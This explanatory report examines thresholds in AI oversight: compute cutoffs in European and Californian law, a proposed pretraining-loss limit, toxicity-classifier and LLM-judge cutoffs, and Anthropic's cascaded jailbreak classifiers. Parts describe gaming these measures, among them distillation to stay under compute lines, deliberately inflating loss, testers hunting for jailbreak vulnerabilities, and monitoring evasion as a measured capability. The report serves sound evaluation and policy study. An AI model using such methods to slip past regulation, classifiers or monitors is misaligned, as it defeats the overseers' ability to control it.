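A 6 percent difference in training data changes a model's classification. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 percent, so the true figure for the first model could be between 6.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.25 × 10²⁵. If an estimate falls between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵, the true value could be on either side of the threshold. This uncertainty matters little for the largest models, which are far above the threshold.

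Providers can also calculate training compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. One of the Commission's examples uses H100 chips running at 50 percent of their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, 10,000 chips reach 10²⁵ operations in about 23 days.

Deciding which computation to count is harder than adding it up. The Commission counts computation that contributes to the model's abilities, including computation used to generate private synthetic data (training text that another model produces). If a provider generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. The Commission does not count safety tests, failed experiments or research that only taught the staff something. Without common rules, two companies could do the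 same work and report different totals. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for settling such ambiguities, without taking a position on where any cutoff should be.

### The American line at 10²⁶

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The count includes operations the developer later uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Because the threshold is part of the definition, a developer cannot get a model exempted by showing that it is weak.

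SB 53 also has a revenue test. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. This exempts small companies from these duties, but it could also exempt a new laboratory that has billions of dollars from investors and few customers.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) notes that SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that registration had opened and that the main duties apply above the same $500 million revenue figure. The Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026 that Illinois had become the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier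 developers, starting in 2028.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that a law on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. This would avoid disputes about which operations belong to which model and would cover dangerous work on models that a company never releases. But legislators would still need a numerical cutoff to decide which developers are large.

### How many models a fixed line covers

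The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, images or video. It based that figure on eight models with roughly one billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ operations to train. It had earlier proposed a different value, but then decided that some of the examples it had used, which were non-commercial research models, were unrepresentative.

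The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ and another 126 that might be. The 126 uncertain cases show how hard it is for outsiders to apply a compute cutoff when developers do not publish their figures. For the 10²⁵ cutoff, the AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of the models with systemic risk.

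More models will pass any fixed threshold as long as training runs keep growing. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, training computation triples. At that rate, a developer whose largest model uses 10²⁴ operations would pass 10²⁵ in about two years and 10²⁶ about two years later. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the July 2026 text still sets it at 10²⁵.

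### The case for compute

The greatest advantage of compute as a measure is that developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, because large training runs take months to plan. A capability test needs an existing model, which someone could already have stolen or misused before the test gives a result. Compute is also easy to estimate, and it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number.

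The figure also has some connection to danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* notes that models have so far become more capable as training compute has increased. Because only well-funded organizations can afford 10²⁵ operations, a cutoff that high exempts most universities and small companies without anyone having to examine their models.

Nothing special happens at 10²⁵ operations, but LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that setting a speed limit at 65 miles per hour instead of 66 is also somewhat arbitrary. Governments set such limits anyway because they keep a rule narrow and proportionate. The comparison is only partly fair, because a car at 65 miles per hour is about as dangerous this year as last year, while the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year.

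### The case against compute

Better algorithms are the main reason a fixed compute cutoff becomes outdated. In Anthropic's example, algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year. An ability that takes 10²⁵ operations to produce today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ the year after. A fixed cutoff would then miss models as capable as those it was written to catch, while still covering large models that have only harmless abilities. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that compute is at best a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Its members include developers that such laws would cover, but its argument holds regardless.

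Developers can also stay under the line through *distillation*, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. This transfers some of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computation. The Commission does not count the computation used to train the large "parent" model. For example, training a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If a parent with 400 billion parameters generates one trillion of those tokens, that adds about 8 × 10²³ operations, at two per parameter per token. The total is 2.6 × 10²⁴, about a quarter of the European line.

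Training-compute cutoffs also exclude the computation a model does when people use it, so its total stays the same whether a user lets it work for a minute or a week. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* compares extra training to better intuition and extra computation during use to more careful, methodical thinking. The extra computation during use can matter a lot. In AISI's tests, models solved some hacking tasks only with a budget of 50 million tokens.

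The training-compute totals in European and Californian law both include reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. But reinforcement learning can improve a model far more than its share of the computation would suggest, so the total may still not track the model's ability.

### A limit on pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *pretraining loss* as a measure that takes better algorithms into account. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. For each token in a text the model has not seen, an evaluator takes the probability p that the model gave to the correct token and calculates −ln p. The loss is the average of these values, and a lower loss means better predictions.

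According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, these losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct token. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. In a passage that Manheim quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

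Models could reach the limit quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old pace but less than five months at the new one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as evidence that pretraining is still improving. The data cover only 13 models, though, and the test text comes from OpenAI's own code.

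Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied to OpenAI's proposal on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit, including that it ignores reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) give figures comparing OpenAI's models on Anthropic's capability index.

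| Models | Pretraining loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | roughly the same | 127 and 149 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit between the last two would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly points out that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behavior.

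Another drawback is that a company could make its model's loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and since −ln 0 is infinite, its average loss would be infinite too. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

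Kaplan also warned against comparing the two companies' published loss values. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve — and Says OpenAI's Speed Limit Won't Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Part of the problem, Manheim explains, is that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. If one company divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their average losses per token are 0.92 and 0.67. The second model would appear to have passed Pachocki's window, while the first would seem no better than GPT-4.

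This objection is the easiest to answer. Companies could divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily put together a shared set of test texts. They worry more that companies held at the limit would keep finding better training methods, and could then advance very quickly once someone lifted or broke it. They still favor the proposal as a start, because it would slow development and developers could add other limits later.

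Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures cover much of what loss leaves out, but each would need its own cutoff, and METR's estimates of the speedup at Anthropic varied widely depending on the analysis.

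## Toxicity cutoffs in model testing

In tests for abusive language, a classifier scores each text a model writes, usually from 0 to 1, and a cutoff determines whether the text counts as toxic. A formula then turns these results into a percentage for the whole model. A headline such as "toxic in 40% of cases" therefore depends on the classifier, the cutoff and the formula as well as on the model.

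For most of the past decade, the usual toxicity classifier was the Perspective API, a free online service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the service, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

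### Twenty-five chances to fail

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known of these tests, *RealToxicityPrompts*. They cut 100,000 sentences from web pages in half and used the first halves as prompts for language models. For each prompt, they generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens and counted a continuation as toxic if Perspective scored it at 0.5 or more. A model failed a prompt if any of the 25 continuations was toxic. GPT-2 failed 48 percent of the non-toxic prompts, and GPT-3 failed 50 percent.

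A prompt fails if at least one of its k continuations is toxic, just as pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. These figures are therefore the share of prompts that fail, which is easy to mistake for the share of output that is toxic. If each continuation is independently toxic with probability p, the failure rate per prompt is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Toxic share of continuations | Any of 5 | Any of 10 | Any of 25 |
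|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 40% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 72% |

A model can thus be described as "toxic in 40% of cases" when only 2 percent of its continuations are toxic. Someone who read one continuation per prompt would see toxic text about once in 50 prompts. If a higher cutoff halved the rate per continuation to 1 percent, the reported 40 percent would fall to 22 percent.

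The any-of-25 rule makes sense for a product that will answer similar prompts many times, where one abusive answer can do damage. But it also magnifies the classifier's mistakes. If a model never wrote anything toxic and Perspective wrongly flagged 2 percent of its continuations, about 40 percent of prompts would still have at least one continuation flagged as toxic. Three members of Gehman's team judged 100 texts by GPT-2 and agreed with Perspective on 80 percent of them, compared with 88 percent for web documents. That much disagreement could easily include false positives at a 2 percent rate.

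Readers also can't calculate the rate per continuation from the headline figure, because different rates can produce the same figure. If 40 percent of the prompts always led to toxic text and the rest never did, the headline figure would still be 40 percent, but the average rate would be 40 percent too. Prompts differ a great deal. Gehman and colleagues found 327 that led every model, including those they had tried to detoxify, to write at least one text scoring 0.9.

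The settings used to generate text matter for the same reason. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested 100 malicious prompts while varying the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual prompts became much more spread out. Two settings with the same average can therefore give different results under an any-of-k rule. Chouldechova and colleagues compare mismatched success rates to a medical study that reports two-year survival for a new treatment and three-year survival for the old one.

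Even the original paper contains such a mismatch. Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt, instead of 25, when they tested PPLM, a method for making GPT-2 less toxic, because each continuation took 14 seconds. PPLM's failure rate on non-toxic prompts was 17 percent, compared with 23 percent for the best of the methods that retrained the model. If PPLM's figure counts only its 10 continuations, the figure for 25 could be from 17 to 37 percent, depending on how much the prompts differ. It is therefore unclear which method worked better.

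Gehman and colleagues also reported a measure that has no cutoff. It takes the highest toxicity score among each prompt's continuations and averages those scores across prompts. This distinguishes a text that scores 0.51 from one that scores 0.99, but it still depends on how many texts the model generates. When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, its expected highest score was 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100.

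### Where the cutoffs came from

Researchers studying social media have used Perspective with very different cutoffs. Saveski, Roy and Roy (2021), in *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter*, and Aleksandric, Pankaj and colleagues (2023), in *Sadness, Anger, or Anxiety*, labeled tweets by hand and looked for the cutoff that best fitted the labels. Tufa, Markov and Vossen (2024), in *The Constant in HATE*, and Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, relied on advice or custom. To limit false positives, Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, chose a strict cutoff on Perspective's separate severe-toxicity score.

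| Study | Texts | Cutoff | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | Web text and model output | 0.5 | Reading the score as a probability |
| Saveski and colleagues | Tweets about news and elections | 0.531 | Balance of precision and recall on 600 labeled tweets |
| Aleksandric and colleagues | Random Twitter conversations | 0.6 | Highest accuracy on 943 labeled tweets |
| Tufa and colleagues | Reddit comments in six languages | 0.75 | Perspective's documentation |
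| Habibi and colleagues | Political tweets | 0.8 | Common use |
| Kumar and colleagues | Reddit comments | 0.9 (severe toxicity) | Precision of 75 percent |

(Recall is another name for the true positive rate.)

The case for 0.5 rests on calibration. Gehman and colleagues argued that Jigsaw had calibrated the scores, so a text above 0.5 was more likely toxic than not. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that, according to Jigsaw's own documentation, the calibration data were half toxic and half harmless. Most real collections of text contain far less toxic material. To convert a score s to a collection in which a share b of the texts is toxic, one multiplies the odds:

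odds of being toxic = s/(1 − s) × b/(1 − b).

If 5 percent of the texts are toxic and they otherwise resemble Jigsaw's data, a text that scores 0.5 has only a 5 percent chance of being toxic. The chance is about 32 percent at a score of 0.9 and reaches 50 percent only at 0.95. The natural-looking cutoff of 0.5 is therefore much too low for flagging texts that are probably toxic in such a collection.

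Aleksandric and colleagues had the opposite problem. Their labels came from the right kind of text, but they measured success by accuracy, which was a poor choice because 879 of their 943 tweets were harmless. A program that flagged nothing would have been 93 percent accurate. Their cutoff of 0.6 was 95 percent accurate, and cutoffs of 0.7 and 0.8 reached 94 percent. That difference is roughly nine tweets, too few to show that 0.6 is better.

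The 0.531 cutoff has the best justification of the six. Saveski and colleagues had three people label each of 3,000 tweets, used 600 of the tweets to choose the cutoff, and tested it on the rest, where it was 82 percent accurate. They also found the same patterns when they repeated their analyses with cutoffs of 0.6 and 0.7, so their conclusions about how toxic conversations spread don't depend on the exact cutoff.

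Tufa and colleagues wanted to find as many toxic comments as possible, but the recommended cutoff of 0.75 was a poor choice for that. At 0.75, Perspective caught only 8 percent of the comments that native speakers had labeled toxic. A simple list of offensive words caught 53 percent, and Tufa and colleagues preferred it despite many more false alarms. A lower Perspective cutoff would have caught at least as many toxic comments as 0.75 did.

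In their Reddit study, Kumar and colleagues aimed for precision by setting a cutoff of 0.9 for severe toxicity. They report a precision of 0.75 and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.02. Those figures imply that the cutoff caught only about 1 percent of the toxic comments in the labeled data. They openly accepted this because they cared more about clean data than about the total. They used the strict cutoff to identify abusive accounts, then considered lower ones for those accounts' other comments.

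| Cutoff for severe toxicity | Comments flagged | Precision, abusive accounts | Precision, other accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 million | 56% | 19% |
| 0.7 | 27 million | 68% | 22% |
| 0.8 | 14 million | 72% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 1.7 million | 79% | none flagged |

The number of flagged comments by abusive accounts falls by a factor of almost 40 from the top row to the bottom. Kumar and colleagues chose a cutoff of 0.8, which gave them eight times as many comments as 0.9 with only slightly lower precision. The same cutoff would have worked badly for other accounts, where most of the flagged comments were harmless because people who had never posted anything extremely abusive wrote fewer toxic comments.

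### Different readers and languages

These studies treat human labels as the truth, but people disagree about what is toxic. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues had 17,280 Americans rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five people rating each. The typical rater considered only about half of the comments that Perspective scored above 0.9 to be at least moderately toxic. The comments on which Perspective's scores were furthest above the ratings mostly contained swearing that the raters did not mind. One profane compliment scored 0.83, although every rater found it harmless.

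The labels in this survey also depend on a cutoff. Participants chose from five levels and rated 53 percent of the comments "not toxic", 39 percent slightly or moderately toxic, and 8 percent very or extremely toxic. The share of ratings counted as toxic is 47 percent if the cutoff is anything above "not toxic", but 8 percent if it is at least "very toxic". Kumar and colleagues drew the line between "slightly" and "moderately", which is reasonable but no more natural than the alternatives.

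With other factors held constant, LGBTQ+ participants had 1.6 times the odds of other participants of calling a comment toxic. Kumar and colleagues also looked for the Perspective cutoff that best predicted which comments each participant did not want to see. The median was 0.61, but for more than a fifth of participants the best cutoff was zero, which would flag every comment. Average accuracy rose from 37 percent with a single cutoff to 68 percent with personal ones. Each person rated only 20 comments, though, so some of this gain probably comes from fitting the cutoffs to chance patterns in those ratings.

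The same score can also mean different things in different languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97, so any ordinary cutoff would flag only the English one. They also report that Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. A model tested in several languages could therefore look worst in German even if it were equally polite in all of them. At the 0.75 cutoff, Tufa and colleagues found that 82 percent of flagged Spanish comments were toxic but only 31 percent of flagged German ones, although the German sample contained just 13 toxic comments.

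Dialect has a similar effect within English. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective disproportionately flags African American English, LGBTQ+ content, and slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. With a single cutoff, harmless text of these kinds is more likely to count as toxic. Developers can then make a model look safer by training it to avoid the dialect. Separate cutoffs could reduce the imbalance, but a tester would first have to identify the dialect. Changing the cutoff also cannot correct a classifier that ranks texts wrongly. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of congressional tweets in which Perspective matched human judgments of incivility poorly at every cutoff.

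### A classifier that changed without notice

Even within one language, the same cutoff can classify a text differently after the scoring model is updated. Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without announcing every update, and users could not call an older version. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring the RealToxicityPrompts texts with Perspective in February 2023. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 in the published 2020 data to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had changed from non-toxic to toxic.

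Many of the changes were improvements. The score for the beginning of a sentence about arthropods fell from 0.84 in 2020 to 0.11, and some vulgar prompts that the old version had missed now scored high. But old and new results still could not be compared. One detoxification method was published with an average worst-case toxicity of 33.2 percent, and a few months later the same texts scored 23.6 percent. Anyone who compared a new method with the published figure could have credited the new method with a reduction that came from Jigsaw's update.

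Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the outputs of 37 models on HELM, a public benchmark that ranked models partly by the share of their continuations that Perspective flagged as toxic. HELM had added the models at different times and kept their original scores. The toxic share changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd when its toxic share fell from 10.7 to 9.0 percent, because many models had nearly the same score. The least toxic models mostly kept their positions.

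HELM's figures were not comparable with the original test's either. HELM drew five continuations per prompt instead of 25, which by itself lowers the failure rate per prompt, and it used Perspective's score for the first flagged section of a text instead of the score for the whole text.

Pozzobon and colleagues advised researchers to rescore all the texts in a comparison at the same time. Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but researchers will be unable to rescore texts with it once it closes after December 31, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking new requests for access after February and is not helping users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which researchers can use as a reference for old results but not to score the output of new models.

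The obvious replacements have some of the same weaknesses. Detoxify, an open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers 7 languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but its standard model name points to the latest version, so the model may change. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, whose weights are public, let users define violations in a prompt. This makes the definition visible and adaptable, but two researchers using the same classifier may apply different definitions.

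### Language models as judges

Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, without its context. Testers of current models often want to know whether a long answer would help someone do harm, so they ask another language model to judge it. The judge receives the request, the answer and written instructions, and usually returns "harmful" or "not harmful". There may be no numerical cutoff to report, and the wording of the instructions determines how strict the judge is.

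Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, measured how much the wording of a judge's instructions affects its verdicts. Six models answered 400 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same answers under 12 sets of instructions, all of which defined harm as specific information that someone could act on. The last column below applies an invented limit of 10 percent harmful answers.

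| Model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Instructions under which it stays below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 0 of 12 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 2 of 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 3 of 12 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 6 of 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 12 of 12 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 12 of 12 |

Kimi K2.5 would pass with half of the sets of instructions and fail with the other half. The models' ranking varied less than their rates. DeepSeek V3 ranked last with every set, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked safer than GLM-5 with nine sets, less safe with two and equally safe with one.

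Zhang had expected the grading method to matter. Half of the instructions told the judge to break an answer into separate claims and call it harmful if any claim was dangerous. The others asked for one overall assessment. The average harmful rate was 10.7 percent with the claim-by-claim method and 13.6 percent with the overall one. Rewording the instructions without changing the method had a larger effect, shifting a model's rate by an average of 10.8 points and by as much as 20. One set of phrasings, which described the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist" in some versions, usually produced the highest rates. Zhang had no human labels to show which instructions were most accurate.

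Most of the variation came from requests about copyright, where the harmful rate moved by almost 40 points. Copyright accounts for a quarter of the requests, so this alone could shift the overall rate by about 10 points. The rate moved by 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests and by 3.5 for cybercrime. Testers mainly concerned with weapons or hacking therefore have less reason to worry about phrasing than they might think from the headline figures, provided the results are reported separately for each category.

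Zhang also ran a version with three judge models. The average rank correlation between pairs of model rankings, where 1 means the same order, was 0.89 with one judge and 0.74 with three. GLM-5 labeled 14.2 percent of answers harmful, compared with about 8 percent for the other two judges. But the judges did not all receive the same instructions, so this difference could come from the judges, the wording of their instructions, or both.

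In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same 3,534 answers to clinical questions and agreed on 67 percent. GPT-5.4-nano called 1,147 answers unsafe that Claude did not, and Claude called 15 unsafe that GPT-5.4-nano did not. The study was testing an added prompt meant to make models' answers safer. The prompt reduced unsafe answers by 24.7 percentage points when GPT-5.4-nano was the judge and by 13.1 points when Claude was.

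The disagreement would be one-sided like this if the two judges ranked answers similarly but drew the line in different places. The gap between the judges was 54 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers and less than 5 for Grok 4.3's, perhaps because many of Gemini's answers fell between the two lines. A tester therefore can't correct for a strict judge by subtracting a fixed amount from every model's rate.

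Judges may also disagree about what safety means. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), several LLM judges rated answers on six criteria. Their ratings were generally closest for answers about violence. For advice in regulated fields, Anthropic's Haiku rated most answers unsafe, with the explanation that a language model should not give such advice at all. Changing a numerical cutoff would not settle that disagreement, which is about which answers are acceptable in principle.

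*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with human labels on answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. For the judge JailJudge, the ROC curves for answers from Llama 3.1 8B were mostly close to the diagonal, which means it flagged harmful and harmless answers at about the same rate, whatever the cutoff. A stricter cutoff would lower the reported success rate of the attacks without making the verdicts more accurate.

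*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its judge and had GPT-4o check 250 of the verdicts. Claude's verdicts agreed closely with those of human raters. The two judges also found similar rates of unsafe answers, with one flagging 21 (8.4 percent) and the other 19 (7.6 percent). But they flagged only 14 of the same answers and disagreed on 12, so they were much more consistent about how often the models gave unsafe answers than about which answers were unsafe.

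## Cutoffs in classifiers that block requests

Companies with highly capable models run classifiers that score requests and replies and intervene when a score passes a cutoff. These classifiers have to work while the model is still writing, whereas researchers can take their time scoring its output. Once a model may have reached a capability threshold, the decision to release it can depend on where the cutoff is set.

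Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and only vetted customers can use Mythos. When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1 about hacking, the request usually goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair. The filters consistently blocked Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's cyber tests, so the company concluded that it gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does. That conclusion depends on the filters, because the underlying model was the best at hacking that Anthropic had released by September 2026. With a higher cutoff, some of the blocked requests would have reached that model.

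### Scoring a reply token by token

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the filters Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One of them, a *linear probe*, takes as input the numbers the model computes internally for each token. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get a *logit*, z, which the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts into a probability of harm. A logit of −3 gives a probability of about 5 percent, 0 gives 50 percent and 3 gives about 95 percent.

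A single token scored above the cutoff blocks the whole reply, so a reply of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 chances to be blocked by mistake. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the logits of neighboring tokens, using windows of 16 tokens in training and a running average in use. If one token in a window has a logit of 12 and the other 15 have −4, the average is −3. The one token would be rated almost certainly harmful on its own, but the average gives the passage about a 5 percent probability of being harmful.

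Cunningham and colleagues compared filters by setting each one's cutoff so that it would refuse 0.1 percent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with chatbots. With 100,000 conversations, that means ranking them from highest score to lowest and putting the cutoff just below the hundredth. This method controls how many ordinary conversations the filter refuses, but not how many dangerous requests it misses. The refusal rate can also differ on other traffic. Three designs with cutoffs set this way refused between 0.036 and 0.073 percent of the exchanges on Anthropic's own service.

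### Two filters in sequence

Running a second language model on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so developers often use a filter that needs less compute first and send only suspicious cases to the stronger model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system for finding objects in images, in which a fast first layer rejected most of the negative examples.

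Each filter has its own cutoff. The invented figures below show how they combine for 1,000 dangerous and 1 million harmless requests.

| First filter passes on (dangerous / harmless) | Second filter blocks (dangerous / harmless) | Requests reaching the second filter | Dangerous requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 1% | 90% / 1% | 10,800 | 720 | 100 |
| 95% / 5% | 90% / 1% | 50,950 | 855 | 500 |
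| 99% / 10% | 90% / 1% | 100,990 | 891 | 1,000 |
| 95% / 5% | 98% / 3% | 50,950 | 931 | 1,500 |

The system's rates are the products of the two filters' rates. In the second row, the system blocks 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5 percent of dangerous requests and 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05 percent of harmless ones. It could not block more than 95 percent of dangerous requests even with a lower second cutoff, because the second filter never receives the 50 that the first lets through. Lowering either the first cutoff (third row) or the second (fourth row) adds 13 or 14 false positives for each extra dangerous request blocked, but lowering the first also doubles the expensive filter's workload.

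Developers have to measure the second filter's error rates on the requests that reach it. Harmless requests that the first filter wrongly flags are more likely than other harmless requests to be wrongly flagged by the second. A developer who measured both filters on ordinary traffic and multiplied their false positive rates would therefore underestimate the number of false positives.

In Anthropic's newest design, the probe is the first filter and a small language model, trained for the task, is the second. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. Out of every million exchanges, the probe passed about 55,000 to the second filter, and the system flagged about 500 for refusal. The probe's cutoff could be low because fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges that crossed it were flagged for refusal.

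The second filter's score is averaged with the first's. The final logit is 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the classifier's. If the probe's logit is 3 and the classifier's is −3, the final logit is 0.3, which corresponds to a 57 percent risk. A cutoff of 50 percent would block the exchange, even though the classifier's logit alone corresponds to a 5 percent risk. If the classifier's logit is −5 instead, the final logit is −0.6, or 35 percent, and the exchange goes through. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On a set of past attacks, their scores were less alike than those of two separate language-model classifiers.

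Another approach is to escalate the cases that the fast first filter is unsure about. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) varies the width of this uncertain band. A wider band takes more computation and misses less, but changing the width barely affected overall quality on four of five datasets. On the fifth, which concerned toxic language, the fast filter's best cutoff was 0.15 instead of about 0.5. With the wider band, most cases there went to the slower second stage, and the average delay rose from 59 to 75 milliseconds. A width that suits one cutoff can therefore be wasteful with another.

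### Attacks stopped, refusals added and running cost

Anthropic's first system of this kind, which Sharma and colleagues presented in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one filter for requests and another for replies. It is named after its "constitution", a set of written rules about allowed and forbidden content, which Anthropic uses to generate training examples. Sharma and colleagues counted the tokens that each classifier would read and write in 1,000 real exchanges, and estimated that the system added 23 percent to the computing cost. It also refused 0.38 percent of real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues say the added cost and the refusals limited its use.

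In the 2026 study, testers tried to make protected models answer eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Design | Running cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Rate per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
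|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and replies (2025 design) | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two language-model filters in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and language model together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the lower cost. If the older design added 23 percent to the cost of running a model, the newest would add less than 1 percent.

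The improvement in refusals is harder to judge. Cunningham and colleagues report that the new system refuses 0.05 percent of traffic, compared with 0.38 percent for the 2025 system, but their own version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073 percent. Most of the reduction therefore came from something other than the new design, perhaps the choice of cutoff. The newest system also refuses slightly more than the two systems immediately before it. These rates include correct refusals, so the share of traffic wrongly refused must be lower.

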